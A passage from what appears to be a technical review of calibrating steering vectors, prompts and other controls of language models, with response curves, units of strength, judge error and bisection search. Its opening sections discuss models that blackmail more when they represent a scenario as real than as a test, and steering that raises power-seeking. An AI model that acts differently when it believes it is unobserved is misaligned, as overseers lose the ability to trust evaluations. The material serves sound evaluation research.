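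Partial suppression like this can make a dangerous model look fairly safe. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it represents the situation as a test and in 20% when it represents it as real. If steering changes the representation from test to real in only a quarter of runs, the observed rate is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 20% = 6.5%, about a third of the 20% rate the researcher wants to measure.

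A researcher who knew that the share was a quarter could calculate backwards from 6.5% to 20%. But if the vector also raised misbehavior by five points for reasons unrelated to evaluation awareness, the observed rate would be 11.5%, and the same calculation would give 40%. The weaker the suppression, the more this calculation magnifies any side effect of the steering.

Testing a method on a model with a known secret can show that it works in principle, but the best coefficient for that model may not suit another. Researchers could avoid the side effects of steering by looking only at tests in which the model's activations give no sign of evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness* suggests this for Claude Mythos Preview, for which about 71% of the simulated audits met that condition. However, the tests a model doesn't recognize as tests may differ from the rest in other ways.

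### Do unrelated vectors have the same effect?

If a vector for evaluation awareness raises the blackmail rate, we want to know whether another vector of similar strength would raise it too. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this on GLM-5, an open-weight model, using Anthropic's method of steering all layers at once. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, Smith's AI-generated summary of their post, reports that unrelated vectors could change the blackmail rate as much as vectors for evaluation awareness.

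One of the unrelated vectors came from two sentences about placing a book on the top or the bottom shelf. Steering toward the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail. Steering toward the top shelf led the model to say it was in an evaluation, and it did not blackmail anyone. The effect of a vector could also rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, as its strength increased.

This weakens the argument that a vector changed behavior because of what its label describes. It doesn't show that evaluation awareness is irrelevant, because the shelf vector seems to have changed evaluation awareness too. The AISI researchers still believe that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real differences between behavior in tests and in use, but they want more evidence. (*SteerCheck* would be one place to start, since *SteerCheck* (2026) asks which controls a researcher needs before crediting an effect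 to a labeled vector.)

Random vectors gave a more reassuring result in another experiment. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a vector made from 270 pairs of prompts that contrasted automated grading with a human evaluator. Steering Qwen3.6-27B toward automated grading made it more misaligned in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, but slightly less misaligned in a blackmail scenario.

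A commenter on *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* repeated part of the work and added a random vector. At a strength of 0.3, the original vector lowered the model's agreeableness score from 77 to 62 and raised its power-seeking score from 19 to 33. The random vector moved them only to 78 and 24. The original label covered two contrasts, one in evaluators and one in grading criteria, which the commenter also tested separately. At the same strength, the evaluator contrast raised power-seeking to 42, while the grading-criteria contrast lowered it to 13.

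The shelf vector and the random vector probably gave different results because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is unlikely to match anything the model uses. A vector made from two sentences follows a difference that the model represents, even if the difference is only about shelves, so the later layers may respond to it much more. That would fit Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's finding that small changes take effect sooner along directions built from contrasting prompts. If a steering vector outperforms a random one, disturbance alone doesn't explain its effect. Comparing it with vectors from many unrelated contrasts is a harder test, and a better one for a claim about what the vector means.

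### From a steered rate to a rate in use

The 72% blackmail rate is good evidence that the "desperate" vector can cause blackmail in an early version of Claude, but it isn't an estimate of how often Claude blackmails people, or even of how often a desperate Claude would. The rate in use is

Σ over situations: (how common the situation is) × (probability of the behavior in that situation)

The experiment doesn't measure how common the situations are, because the researchers invented them. The researchers also chose how much of the vector to add before measuring the probability of blackmail. If each unit of strength added a constant to the log-odds, half the strength would have given a blackmail rate of 46% and twice the strength 96%. Either rate would support the same causal claim as the measured one.

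The change in log-odds is somewhat more useful than the percentage, but it doesn't solve the problem. Going from 22% to 72% multiplies the odds by about 9. If the same multiplier applied in a situation where blackmail normally happens once in 10,000 runs, steering would raise that to about nine. But the multiplier may not apply there, because a coefficient's effect varies so much between prompts.

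Researchers can narrow the gap by testing a range of strengths, which shows whether a conclusion depends on one setting, as it did with anger. They can also steer with random and unrelated vectors to help rule out effects that have nothing to do with the vector's label. Agreement between methods helps too, because different methods are unlikely to share the same errors. In the blackmail study, the "desperate" vector was already active without steering as the model reasoned about its deadline and chose blackmail, and adding more of the vector increased blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the more strongly an emotion vector's natural activity predicted the model's preferences, the more steering with it changed them, with a correlation of 0.85 across 35 emotions.

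These checks mostly strengthen the causal claim. To estimate how often a behavior occurs, researchers also have to find out which strengths resemble what happens without steering. Herbster and colleagues' target rule helps because it defines strength relative to the positions that activations normally take, so a researcher can see when a setting goes beyond them. If blackmail appears only when the "desperate" direction is far more active than it ever becomes in real conversations, the result may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in actual use. Anthropic suggests monitoring the activity of emotion vectors during deployment as an early warning of misbehavior. The same measurements would show how often a model reaches the levels at which steering experiments found a problem.

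## How can the calibration of a control be measured?

Suppose the company with the flattering chatbot says that a setting of 0.4 cuts flattery by ten percentage points. Before anyone else can check this, the company has to specify four things:

- what counts as flattery and who or what scores it, since a person, a judge model and a list of flattering words can give three different response curves
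- which prompts the claim covers, since the effect on requests for business advice may differ from the effect on homework questions
- what the 0.4 measures, which could be a raw coefficient, a fraction of the activation's length or something else
- whether the ten points describe an average over many replies or what a user should expect from one reply

The company should state its error as a standard error if its claim is about averages, or as a range that covers most prompts or replies if its claim is about individual ones.

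### Units of strength

Raw steering coefficients are hard to compare across models. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered several models toward or away from refusing requests and estimated each model's coefficient for half of the full effect. It was about 5 in Llama-3.1-8B and about 2,320 in Gemma-3-12B.

The same push can steer one model and barely affect another, because some models have much longer activation vectors. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) measured the typical contrast between activations for different medical topics, and its length was 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B and 18.1 in Qwen3-8B. A push that steered Qwen changed only 13 of 1,624 answers in Gemma, and a random vector changed 12. When the researchers rescaled the push to 0.55 times each model's own contrast, 118 of Gemma's answers changed. The first result could be mistaken for evidence that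 Gemma resists steering, but the push was too small to test that. The researchers therefore recommend reporting how many outputs changed at all alongside every effect.

The size of the push depends on the vector's length as well as the coefficient. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out that this size is unpredictable when neither the vector nor the coefficient is scaled. *How Far Can You Steer?* notes that giving every vector in a layer the same length solves only part of the problem, because activations also differ in length between layers and models.

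A common solution is to state the push as a fraction of the activation's length:

h ← h + α‖h‖v̂

where v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. At α = 0.1, the push is a tenth as long as the activation in any layer of any model. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* warns that this α has no direct equivalent in methods that rotate activations instead of adding to them. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses a measure that avoids this difficulty, the size of the resulting change relative to the original activation, ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖. By this measure, rotating an activation by 60 degrees without changing its length gives 1, the same as adding a vector as long as the activation.

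When steering strength is measured as a fraction of activation length, a fraction of 1 can be a very large push. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), the activations had average lengths of about 244 to 391, while the vectors for emotions such as fear had lengths of 33 to 59. Pushing by a full activation length would have moved activations about seven times as far as any contrast in the data. A fraction of the natural contrast, as used in the medical study, is easier to interpret, because 1 is then the typical distance between texts that differ in the relevant way.

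Neither fraction equalizes the effect on behavior. Ong and colleagues used fractions of activation length, and the safe ranges still differed widely between models.

KL divergence measures strength by the change in the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. For a small coefficient c,

KL ≈ ½ × c² × F

where F depends on how sensitive the output is to that particular vector. Doubling the coefficient roughly quadruples the KL divergence, just as it quadrupled the added loss in the earlier four-word example. Behavior initially changes in proportion to c, so it changes in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

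An operator can calculate KL divergence for a new temperature, a reworded prompt or a retrained model as well as for a steering vector. KL divergence can also be used to cap a control's strength. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) tries a list of strengths and chooses the largest one that keeps the KL divergence below a limit. But the result depends on which prompts the operator uses and how many tokens they include, and a KL divergence of 0.1 could reflect more flattery, less flattery or a change in punctuation.

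The unit the operator cares about is points on a behavior scale, such as the percentage of replies that flatter the user. No formula converts the other units into this one, so the operator has to measure the response curve. The points mean the same thing to two people only if both use the same scorer.

### Why one strength is not enough

Operators often test a steering coefficient in ordinary chat and then use it in an agent, a model that calls tools and works through several steps. Researchers have measured how well steering carries over by dividing its effect in the agent by its effect in chat at a single coefficient. Pinto measured how the effect changes with the coefficient in both settings and found that this ratio can be very misleading.

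| Model and direction of steering | Half-effect coefficient, chat | Half-effect coefficient, agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, toward refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, toward refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B, away from refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, toward refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B, toward refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, away from refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |

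When Qwen2.5-7B was steered toward refusal, the effect in the agent was ten times the effect in chat at one coefficient and 0.84 times at another. The ratio changes because the agent starts to respond at lower coefficients than the chat model does, while at high coefficients both are near their maximum. In all five cases Pinto checked, steering looked stronger in the agent at some coefficients and weaker at others.

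The fitted maximum effects were almost equal in the two settings, so moving to an agent mostly shifted the curve sideways. Raw differences in the table are misleading because the half-effect coefficient fell by 886 in Gemma and by 12 in Qwen2.5-7B steered toward refusal, yet the proportional changes were nearly the same. Pinto tried to predict the shift for new models and failed, so an operator who moves a calibrated vector into an agent has to measure the curve again.

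Fitting a curve to the measurements can introduce errors. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B toward refusal in the agent, the response reached 0.995 at a coefficient of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, because the text had collapsed. The fitted curve put the half-effect coefficient at 37, where the response was already falling. This made the agent seem to need a much higher coefficient than chat, although the measured points crossed the halfway mark at a lower coefficient in the agent. Pinto excluded the case.

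### Equal disturbance, unequal effects

We can test whether a vector's effect depends on its particular direction by comparing it with other vectors of equal strength. The result depends on how strength is measured. Vectors of the same length can disturb a model's output to very different degrees, so *SteerCheck* compares them at equal KL divergence.

The researchers steered Qwen3-14B at layer 28 with a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, and measured how much the logit difference between two answers changed on 128 questions. For every vector, a program searched for the coefficient that gave a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens on unrelated prompts. The search didn't use the sycophancy scores, so nobody could tune a coefficient to favor a particular vector.

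They compared the original vector with 960 others, 320 of each kind:

- random directions
- random mixtures of the eight directions in which activations varied most
- vectors rebuilt from the original training pairs, after randomly swapping the positive and negative texts within each pair

The original vector raised the score by 4.23. The random directions raised it by 1.12 on average, so about a quarter of the effect came from the size of the disturbance rather than its direction. None of the random directions or mixtures raised the score as much as the original vector, but four of the rebuilt vectors raised it more.

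Those four were nearly the same vector as the original, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 to it. Swapping the texts at random often produces a vector like this. If the pairs differ mostly along one line, the average still lies near that line after some pairs are reversed, pointing one way or the other. A quarter of the rebuilt vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original, so they were a much stricter comparison than random directions.

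Grouping all 960 vectors by their cosine with the original gives these average effects, as a percentage of the original's:

| Cosine with the original vector | −0.88 | −0.49 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | −80% | −17% | 29% | 73% | 85% | 91% | 97% |

All of these vectors disturbed the model's output on the unrelated prompts by the same amount, but their effects ranged from strongly negative to nearly full. *SteerCheck* concludes that matching KL divergence fixes "an operating point rather than a dose". A vector with a cosine of only 0.30 produced almost three quarters of the full effect, so a large effect is weak evidence that an operator has found exactly the right direction. These results come from one behavior at one layer of one model, and the curve may look different elsewhere.

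Although the average was 4.23, the score moved the wrong way by 1.5 or more on at least seven of the 128 questions. *SteerCheck* required a vector to beat all three kinds of comparison both on average and on its worst questions. The original vector beat none of the three on its worst questions, but the researchers had not established how reliably the worst-question test would detect a good vector.

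### When the scorer is wrong

A vector can raise an anti-sycophancy score just by making the model contradict people. *SteerCheck* tested for this with 64 facts, each in two versions, one where the user asserted something false and one where the user was right. It scored Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite in two ways, both based on the probabilities the models gave to correct and incorrect answers. Steering improved all four scores when the user was wrong. When the user was right, it lowered every score except one of Qwen's. This suggests that the models had become more contrary, not more accurate.

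Three people then rated what the models actually wrote. The table gives the change in the share of replies that stated the correct fact:

| Model | User was wrong | User was right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.6 points | 0.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +17.2 points | +3.1 points |

Qwen gave just one more correct reply across the 64 facts. It had looked better on answer probabilities, but only DeepSeek's written replies clearly improved. Replies were limited to 64 tokens and nearly all reached the limit, so longer answers might give a different result. Still, an operator who calibrated these vectors on answer probabilities would have learned little about the replies users see.

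The researchers also tested whether a Gemma model could replace the human raters, requiring a macro-F1 of at least 0.80. F1 combines the share of a category's examples that the model finds with the share of its labels for that category that are correct, and macro-F1 averages this over categories. The model scored 0.562, and its F1 was zero in one of the main categories because it didn't label any of that category's examples correctly. The human raters agreed with each other almost perfectly, so ambiguity in the task doesn't explain the model's low score. The researchers did not use the model's labels to confirm any claim.

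Even a fairly good judge distorts a response curve. Suppose a judge flags 90% of flattering replies and 10% of frank ones. If p is the true rate of flattery,

measured rate = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of flattering replies and 10% of other replies. If steering cuts true flattery from 40% to 20%, the measured rate falls from 42% to 26%, a drop of 16 points instead of 20. The operator can correct for this by having people label a sample of replies and using those labels to estimate the judge's two error rates. But steering can change those rates, for example if the judge mistakes damaged text for flattery, so the sample has to include replies from every setting the operator plans to use.

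### Which amounts can a control produce?

So far we have started with a setting and measured the result. An operator usually wants a particular amount of a behavior and has to find the setting that produces it. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods from control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, to test whether this is possible. The method works on any model and any control, but the paper mostly tests prompts.

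They treat a conversation as a process that a user tries to steer. It begins with some starting prompt, the user asks for a certain amount of a property, the model replies, and a scorer measures the reply. The user can then comment on the result and ask again. Two definitions describe what the user can achieve:

- The reachable set of a starting prompt contains every amount that some allowed sequence of requests produces after a given number of turns.
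- The controllable set contains the amounts that are reachable from at least a share 1 − a of starting prompts. Cheng and colleagues set a to 0.1, so an amount has to be reachable from 90% of them.

For example, if a user can get a sentence of exactly five words after three out of four greetings, then a length of five words is in the controllable set for a = 0.25 but not for a = 0.1.

The method samples requests at random because nobody can try them all. A continuous property, such as formality scored from 0 to 1, is first divided into bins. A tolerance of 0.1 gives ten bins, and the method records which ones the replies fall into. We then need to know how many samples it takes before an empty bin is evidence that replies rarely or never fall there.

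Suppose each sample has a probability of at least p of landing in a certain bin. The chance that m samples all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. If there are N such bins, the chance that the samples miss at least one of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below a failure chance δ, we need

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and m must also be at least N, since each sample can fill only one bin. With 10 bins, a 5% failure chance and a 5% probability threshold,

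log(0.05/10) / log(1 − 0.05) = (−5.298) / (−0.0513) = 103.3

so the operator needs 104 samples for each starting prompt. The calculation assumes nothing about how the model works, which makes it cautious. When Cheng and colleagues checked it on Gemma3-4B, about 40 samples were enough.

A second bound gives the number of starting prompts, k:

k ≥ log(ε × δ_C) / log(1 − a)

Here ε limits how much the estimate may wrongly include, and δ_C is the chance of exceeding that limit. By similar reasoning, if fewer than 90% of starting prompts can reach a bin, the chance that k randomly chosen prompts all reach it is less than 0.9^k. When ε and δ_C are both 0.05, k is 57.

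Combining many starting prompts requires more confidence in each. If the estimate for each prompt has a 95% chance of being complete, the chance that all 57 are complete is 0.95^57, or about 5%. Cheng and colleagues wanted 95% confidence in the combined result, so they used a program to find the division of the permitted error that needed the fewest conversations. For the formality task, this required 61 starting prompts with 204 samples each, or 12,444 conversations. The permitted failure chance per prompt falls from 5% to about 0.03%, but the number of samples per prompt only doubles, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the failure chance.

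The method keeps a bin only if every sampled starting prompt reached it, which is stricter than the definition of the controllable set. A bin that 95% of prompts can reach belongs in that set, but the chance that 61 random prompts can all reach it is about 4%. A footnote in the paper incorrectly states that the method never leaves out such a bin. Full coverage is therefore strong evidence of control, but partial coverage may result from a few starting prompts that can't reach some bins.

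"Unreachable" here also means only that requests of the kind tested land in a bin less than 5% of the time. Other prompts might still reach it, and Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some prompts do produce the most and least formal text.

### Three measures of calibration

A user may be able to reach every amount and still not get the amount they asked for. GenCtrl therefore also compares requests with results in three ways. Rank correlation measures whether asking for more gives more. Linear correlation measures whether the results lie on a straight line when plotted against the requests. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the request and the result. These correspond roughly to knowing the order of the settings, knowing that the steps are equal, and knowing the amount each setting gives.

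Here are three invented models that receive requests for formality levels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8:

| Results | Rank correlation | Linear correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.35, 0.65, 0.75 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.95 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, 0.76 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

All three have a perfect rank correlation. The third also has a perfect linear correlation, though its writing is always fairly formal and changes little with the request. Only the mean absolute error distinguishes the first model, the one a user would want, from the third.

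### Formality and easier tasks

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories with a given percentage of formality, and a neural network scored the results. After a miss, the model received an automatic message with the requested score, the measured score, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Each conversation ran for five turns.

Without examples, no model was fully controllable after five turns, and all three tended to write too formally. When the prompt included five sample sentences with their formality levels, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach the whole range of formality by the fifth turn, while SmolLM3-3B covered 57% of it. Qwen3-4B was the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09.

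Feedback often failed to bring a model to the target, and many conversations overshot it. In one, the user asked Qwen3-4B for 96.31% formality and got 99.72%. After being told this was too formal, the model wrote another sentence that scored 99.64%, and three more corrections didn't help. These misses are within the tolerance of 0.1, but the model was mostly swapping one stiff phrase for another. In another conversation, a single correction moved the score from 12.27% to 25.24%, close to the target of 25.65%.

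In tests of Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all run without examples, coverage kept growing with model size, but the calibration measures improved little beyond about 4 to 8 billion parameters. The largest model had a mean error of about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for random formality levels, but random levels are an easy baseline to beat. A model that ignored every request and always wrote at a formality of 0.5 would also have a mean error of 0.25, so on this measure users gained nothing from the Qwen model's response to their requests.

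The same kind of model can be almost perfectly calibrated on an easier task. When given examples, Qwen3-4B always produced an odd or even number as requested, and both it and Gemma3-4B usually wrote strings of the right length when asked for 1 to 10 characters. But success on one task didn't predict success on another. When asked for sentences with a given average word length, Qwen3-4B could reliably reach only 7% of the range, compared with 61% for Gemma3-4B, and it often fell back on stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox.

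Two image generators gave the clearest example of reach without calibration. They could produce every level of color saturation, but the correlation between the requested and produced levels was below 0.1. A user who asked repeatedly could eventually get any level, but largely by chance.

These models are small and outdated, so their error sizes probably don't apply to today's best systems. The same method still works on those systems because it needs only requests, replies and a scorer.

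### From a measurement to a certificate

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, place this method in a larger framework that also covers control of a model's layers, its token-by-token generation and its training. They restate both bounds and reuse the formality result for Gemma3-4B, but add no new reachability experiment. Their main contribution is to propose that regulators could use such results as certificates of what a deployed system can and cannot be made to do. They also suggest extending the method to several related properties at once, so that an operator could check whether a model can be made less flattering without becoming less warm.

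A certificate would be more informative than a single benchmark score, but Amo Alonso and Pavone overstate what it covers when they write that it holds independently of any particular distribution of prompts. The bounds hold however a model's replies are distributed, but the samples still come from particular requests and starting prompts. Cheng and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't transfer if someone changes the requests, the starting prompts or the scorer. A certificate based on polite requests for formal stories would be no evidence of how the system behaves when a user is trying to break it.

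They also describe another way of combining prompts, which keeps a bin if at least 90% of the sampled prompts reach it. This is closer to the definition of the controllable set, but the bound on the number of prompts no longer follows. For example, a bin that only 89% of all prompts can reach should be left out, but it would pass this test nearly half the time.

### A short protocol

An operator can combine these methods to calibrate any of the four controls:

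1. Write down the behavior, the scorer, the kinds of prompts and the unit of the setting before testing anything.
2. Divide the prompts into two groups, keeping different versions of the same question together.
3. Sweep the setting on one group. Pinto's rule is a sensible minimum, with at least five settings, the largest at least four times the smallest, on both sides of the half-effect point. Read some replies at each setting and discard settings that damage the text.
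4. Fit the response curve to these results and use it to predict the amount of behavior at each setting.
5. Test the predictions on the held-out prompts and report the average error, along with the range that covers 90% of prompts.
6. Report how many prompts moved the wrong way, how many outputs changed at all, and the lowest and highest amounts that the control can produce.
7. Measure side effects, including the length of replies. When Herbster and colleagues steered toward compassion with a fixed coefficient, replies grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at coefficients of 4 and above.
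8. Have people label a sample of replies from every setting, and report the scorer's error rates.

Counting reversals takes many replies per prompt. In the earlier case, steering raises a behavior from 50% to 60%. Suppose it does so on every prompt, so there are no true reversals. If the operator generates ten replies per prompt with steering and ten without, about a quarter of the prompts will appear to move the wrong way by chance. Measuring the change on one prompt to within five points takes about 750 replies in each condition. For multiple-choice questions, the operator can avoid sampling replies by reading the answer probabilities, as Tan and colleagues did, although *SteerCheck* shows that these may not match what the model writes.

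A report on the company's chatbot might read like this, with invented numbers. At a setting of 0.4, flattery fell from 40% to 30% on 400 held-out prompts, and the curve had predicted 31%. The change was between a drop of 24 points and a rise of 3 on 90% of the prompts, and flattery rose on 7% of all the prompts. Replies became 6% shorter, and agreement with plain facts fell by one point. Settings that left the text intact could produce flattery rates between 12% and 55%. The judge missed 8% of the replies that people labeled as flattering and wrongly flagged 5% of the others.

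## Can a control of unknown strength still be used accurately?

An operator can get a particular amount of behavior from a control without knowing how strong it is. One way is to measure the response curve in advance and use it to look up the setting that produces the desired amount. The other is to try a setting, measure the result and adjust the setting. Zhou and colleagues took the first approach with phrases, and it also works for steering.

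### Reading the curve backwards

Jin and colleagues developed *Persona Dosing* so that a researcher can ask a model for, say, a sycophancy score of 60 out of 100. The method has four steps:

1. Train a small network that shifts a language model's activations toward a trait, given a description of the trait. A number called the flow time sets how far the activations move. The training examples are replies that clearly express the trait. None of them carries a requested intensity, so the flow time still has no behavioral unit.
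2. Try 13 flow times from 0 to 3 on ten calibration questions, with ten replies to each question, and have a judge model score every reply.
3. Fit a curve that never falls to the 13 average scores.
4. Find the flow time at which the curve reaches the requested score, and use it on new questions.

The third step, isotonic regression, removes small reversals by averaging neighboring scores that are in the wrong order. Suppose settings of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 give average scores of 4, 22, 18 and 50. Because 22 and 18 are out of order, the fit replaces both with 20. A request for 35 is halfway between 20 and 50, which gives a setting of 1.25. A request for 60 is above the curve's highest score, so the method marks it as unreachable.

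These are average scores on ten new questions for four of the seven traits in Qwen3-8B:

| Requested score | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 12.9 | 37.1 | 56.3 | 80.5 |
| Humor | 21.0 | 38.3 | 63.1 | unreachable |
| Evil | 7.5 | 23.9 | 54.3 | unreachable |
| Hallucination | unreachable | 39.0 | 55.6 | 61.3 |

Across all seven traits, the average error was 6.1 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 6.2 in Qwen and 4.7 in Gemma-3-4B, though only half of Gemma's 28 requests were reachable. Some individual misses were large. In the last row of the table, raising the request from 60 to 80 raised the result by less than 6 points.

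An ordinary steering vector benefits from the same procedure. With a later version of the Qwen controller, the learned network reached 11 of 12 requests with an average error of 6.2 points, and a calibrated steering vector reached 9 with an average error of 8.2. These averages cover different requests, so they don't show that the network is more accurate. On 17 requests that both methods could reach in Llama, scores from three other judge models showed no clear difference in accuracy, but the network's text scored much higher for coherence with all three. The accuracy therefore seems to come mostly from measuring the curve, while the network adds range and coherence.

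The requested score is an average over questions and replies. When Jin and colleagues requested a sycophancy score of 40 from Llama, one reply to a question about smartphones scored 83. Replies to the same question scored 86 when they requested 60, and 84 when they requested 80. A researcher comparing groups of replies can tolerate this variation, but a user who asks one question may get a reply that scores far from the requested value.

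Each trait in each model needs its own curve, and the curve can go out of date. A sycophancy score of 40 required a flow time of 0.38 in Llama, 1.11 in Qwen and 0.30 in Gemma. When the researchers trained the Qwen controller further, the flow time for a score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. They didn't test the old setting on the new controller. But the new curve reaches 80 at a flow time of 1.18, so someone who kept using 1.49 would probably get a score above 80 instead of 60.

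Calibration can also aim to match human survey data. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) tries coefficients from 0 to 0.6 and keeps the one that brings a model's answers closest to a target country's position in the World Values Survey. It uses separate questions for choosing the coefficient and for the final test.

### Searching with only a direction

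An operator who needs only one amount doesn't have to measure the whole curve. If behavior always moves in the same direction as the setting rises, the operator can use bisection. They try the middle of the range, see whether the result is too high or too low, discard the half that can't contain the answer, and repeat with the other half.

Suppose our company wants to cut flattery to 30% of replies, and knows only that flattery falls as it raises a setting that runs from 0 to 2. In this invented example, 40% of replies are flattering at a setting of 0, and each unit of the setting lowers the log-odds of flattery by 1.3, but the company knows neither number.

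| Measurement | Setting | Flattery | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15%, too low | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 26%, too low | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 33%, too high | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 29%, too low | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.3125 | 31%, too high | 0.3125 to 0.375 |

Each measurement halves the range, so five reduce it from 2 to 2/32, or about 0.06. This range contains the right setting, 0.34. Five more measurements would reduce the range to 0.002.

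Knowing the direction is essential. If a company wrongly believed that the setting raised flattery, it would respond to the first result by moving the setting up, and to every later result by moving it further up. The setting would end near 2, where flattery is about 5%.

Researchers already use this kind of search. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) asked simulated people to choose between 50 tokens for certain and a gamble with equal chances of a larger or smaller prize. A more cautious person needs a larger prize before switching to the gamble. The researchers tried a coarse grid of steering strengths, then used bisection to find the strength that moved the switching point to a chosen prize. *Steer Like the LLM* uses bisection to find the coefficient at which text falls to a given level of coherence, so that it can compare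 steering methods at the same level.

Bisection works only on a single setting whose values have an order. An operator who also has to choose the layer must search more widely, because neighboring layers may not have similar effects. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) allows 50 trials for a search over every layer and nine coefficients, and notes that each trial requires many replies and a judge to score them.

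### How the search breaks down

The table assumes perfect measurements. With 100 replies per setting, the standard error of the flattery rate is about 4.6 percentage points near the target. The third measurement, whose true value is 32.5%, would come out below 30% about three times in ten. The company would then discard the half that contains the answer, and plain bisection never returns to it. The search would end near 0.25, where flattery is only 2.5 points too high. Large mistakes are unlikely because the first measurement is so far from the target. But once the flattery rates at the remaining settings differ by less than the noise, more measurements of 100 replies each are a waste of money.

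Scoring more replies doesn't correct the error from a biased scorer. The judge from the previous section mislabels 10% of flattering replies and 10% of frank ones, so when it labels 30% of replies as flattering, the true rate is 25%. If the company's target is 30%, bisection would very precisely find a setting that produces 25%, and the judge's labels would still show 30%.

Delay matters if the company adjusts the setting continuously instead of waiting for each result. Suppose flattery is at 40%, the target is 30%, and each unit of the setting lowers flattery by 10 points. Every day the company corrects the whole reported gap, but the report describes flattery two days earlier. The company therefore keeps correcting a gap it has already closed, and flattery goes from 40% to 30%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 70% on successive days. If it corrected only a third of the reported gap each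 day, flattery would overshoot by about 3 points and then settle. So besides the sign of the control's effect, the company needs at least a rough upper limit on its strength to know what size of correction is safe. With a training reward, the company has to wait anyway, because each result takes a new training run.

The most serious failure is reversal, where raising the steering coefficient weakens the trait. Many traits strengthen as the coefficient rises, peak, and then weaken. Past the peak, an operator who sees too little of the trait will raise the coefficient and weaken it further. Measuring the trait at a few settings across the whole range before starting the search will usually reveal the peak. These measurements won't reveal individual prompts that move the wrong way throughout the range if they are averaged over prompts, so bisection on an average finds a setting that works only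 for the average.

### The sign of the gain

Control theory, the engineering of systems that regulate themselves, has a close equivalent of direction-only control. *Adaptive Control with Global Exponential Stability for Parameter-Varying Nonlinear Systems* (2022) splits the number that multiplies a controller's input into its sign, the "control direction", and its size, the "control gain magnitude". Engineers design many adaptive controllers assuming they know the sign but not the size.

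The simplest case shows why this can be enough. Let *y* be a system's distance from its target, and let *u* be the controller's input:

dy/dt = ay + bu

Nobody knows *a* or *b*, except that *b* is positive. If the controller sets u = −ky, the equation becomes

dy/dt = (a − bk)y

and *y* shrinks to zero once *k* is larger than a/b. The controller doesn't need to know a/b. It can keep raising *k*, for example at the rate y², for as long as *y* differs from zero. If *b* were negative, the same rule would push the system away from the target ever harder.

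It was long unclear whether a controller could work without knowing the sign. According to *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020), Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could do so for every system of a standard linear kind, and Nussbaum proved him wrong. Nussbaum's controller sets u = N(k)y, where N swings between positive and negative values. *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* (2025) gives N(k) = k sin √k as one function that works. As *k* grows, the controller pushes one way and then the other, with increasing force, until *y* settles. *Funnel control* (2023), a survey, describes this as a gain that can "probe" in both directions.

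An operator shouldn't copy Nussbaum's method, because it involves deliberately making the behavior worse, possibly by a lot. Testing both directions on held-out prompts is much easier. Nussbaum's guarantee is also fragile. As *An extension of the Georgiou-Smith example* (2014) explains, Georgiou and Smith showed that his controller is not robust to fast dynamics that the model of the system leaves out. *Extremum Seeking Nonlinear Regulator with Concurrent Uncertainties in Exosystems and Control Directions* (2023) cites a counterexample showing that such methods don't always work when there are several variables, or when the number multiplying the input varies over time and its sign is unknown. A steering vector's effect also varies from one prompt to the next.

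Even the simpler controller with a known sign assumes that a harder push always has a larger effect. Language models violate this assumption, because their text becomes incoherent under strong steering. Measurement noise alone would also keep raising *k*, which rises whenever the measured *y* isn't exactly zero. An operator can still correct a language model toward a target without knowing a control's strength, but only within a tested range and with a reliable measurement.

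### Feedback on activations

Most industrial controllers are PID controllers, which combine three corrections. The proportional term responds to the current error, the integral term to the sum of past errors, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. A heater with only the proportional term settles below its target, because it stays on only while some error remains. The integral term removes this offset but can cause overshoot, which the derivative term dampens.

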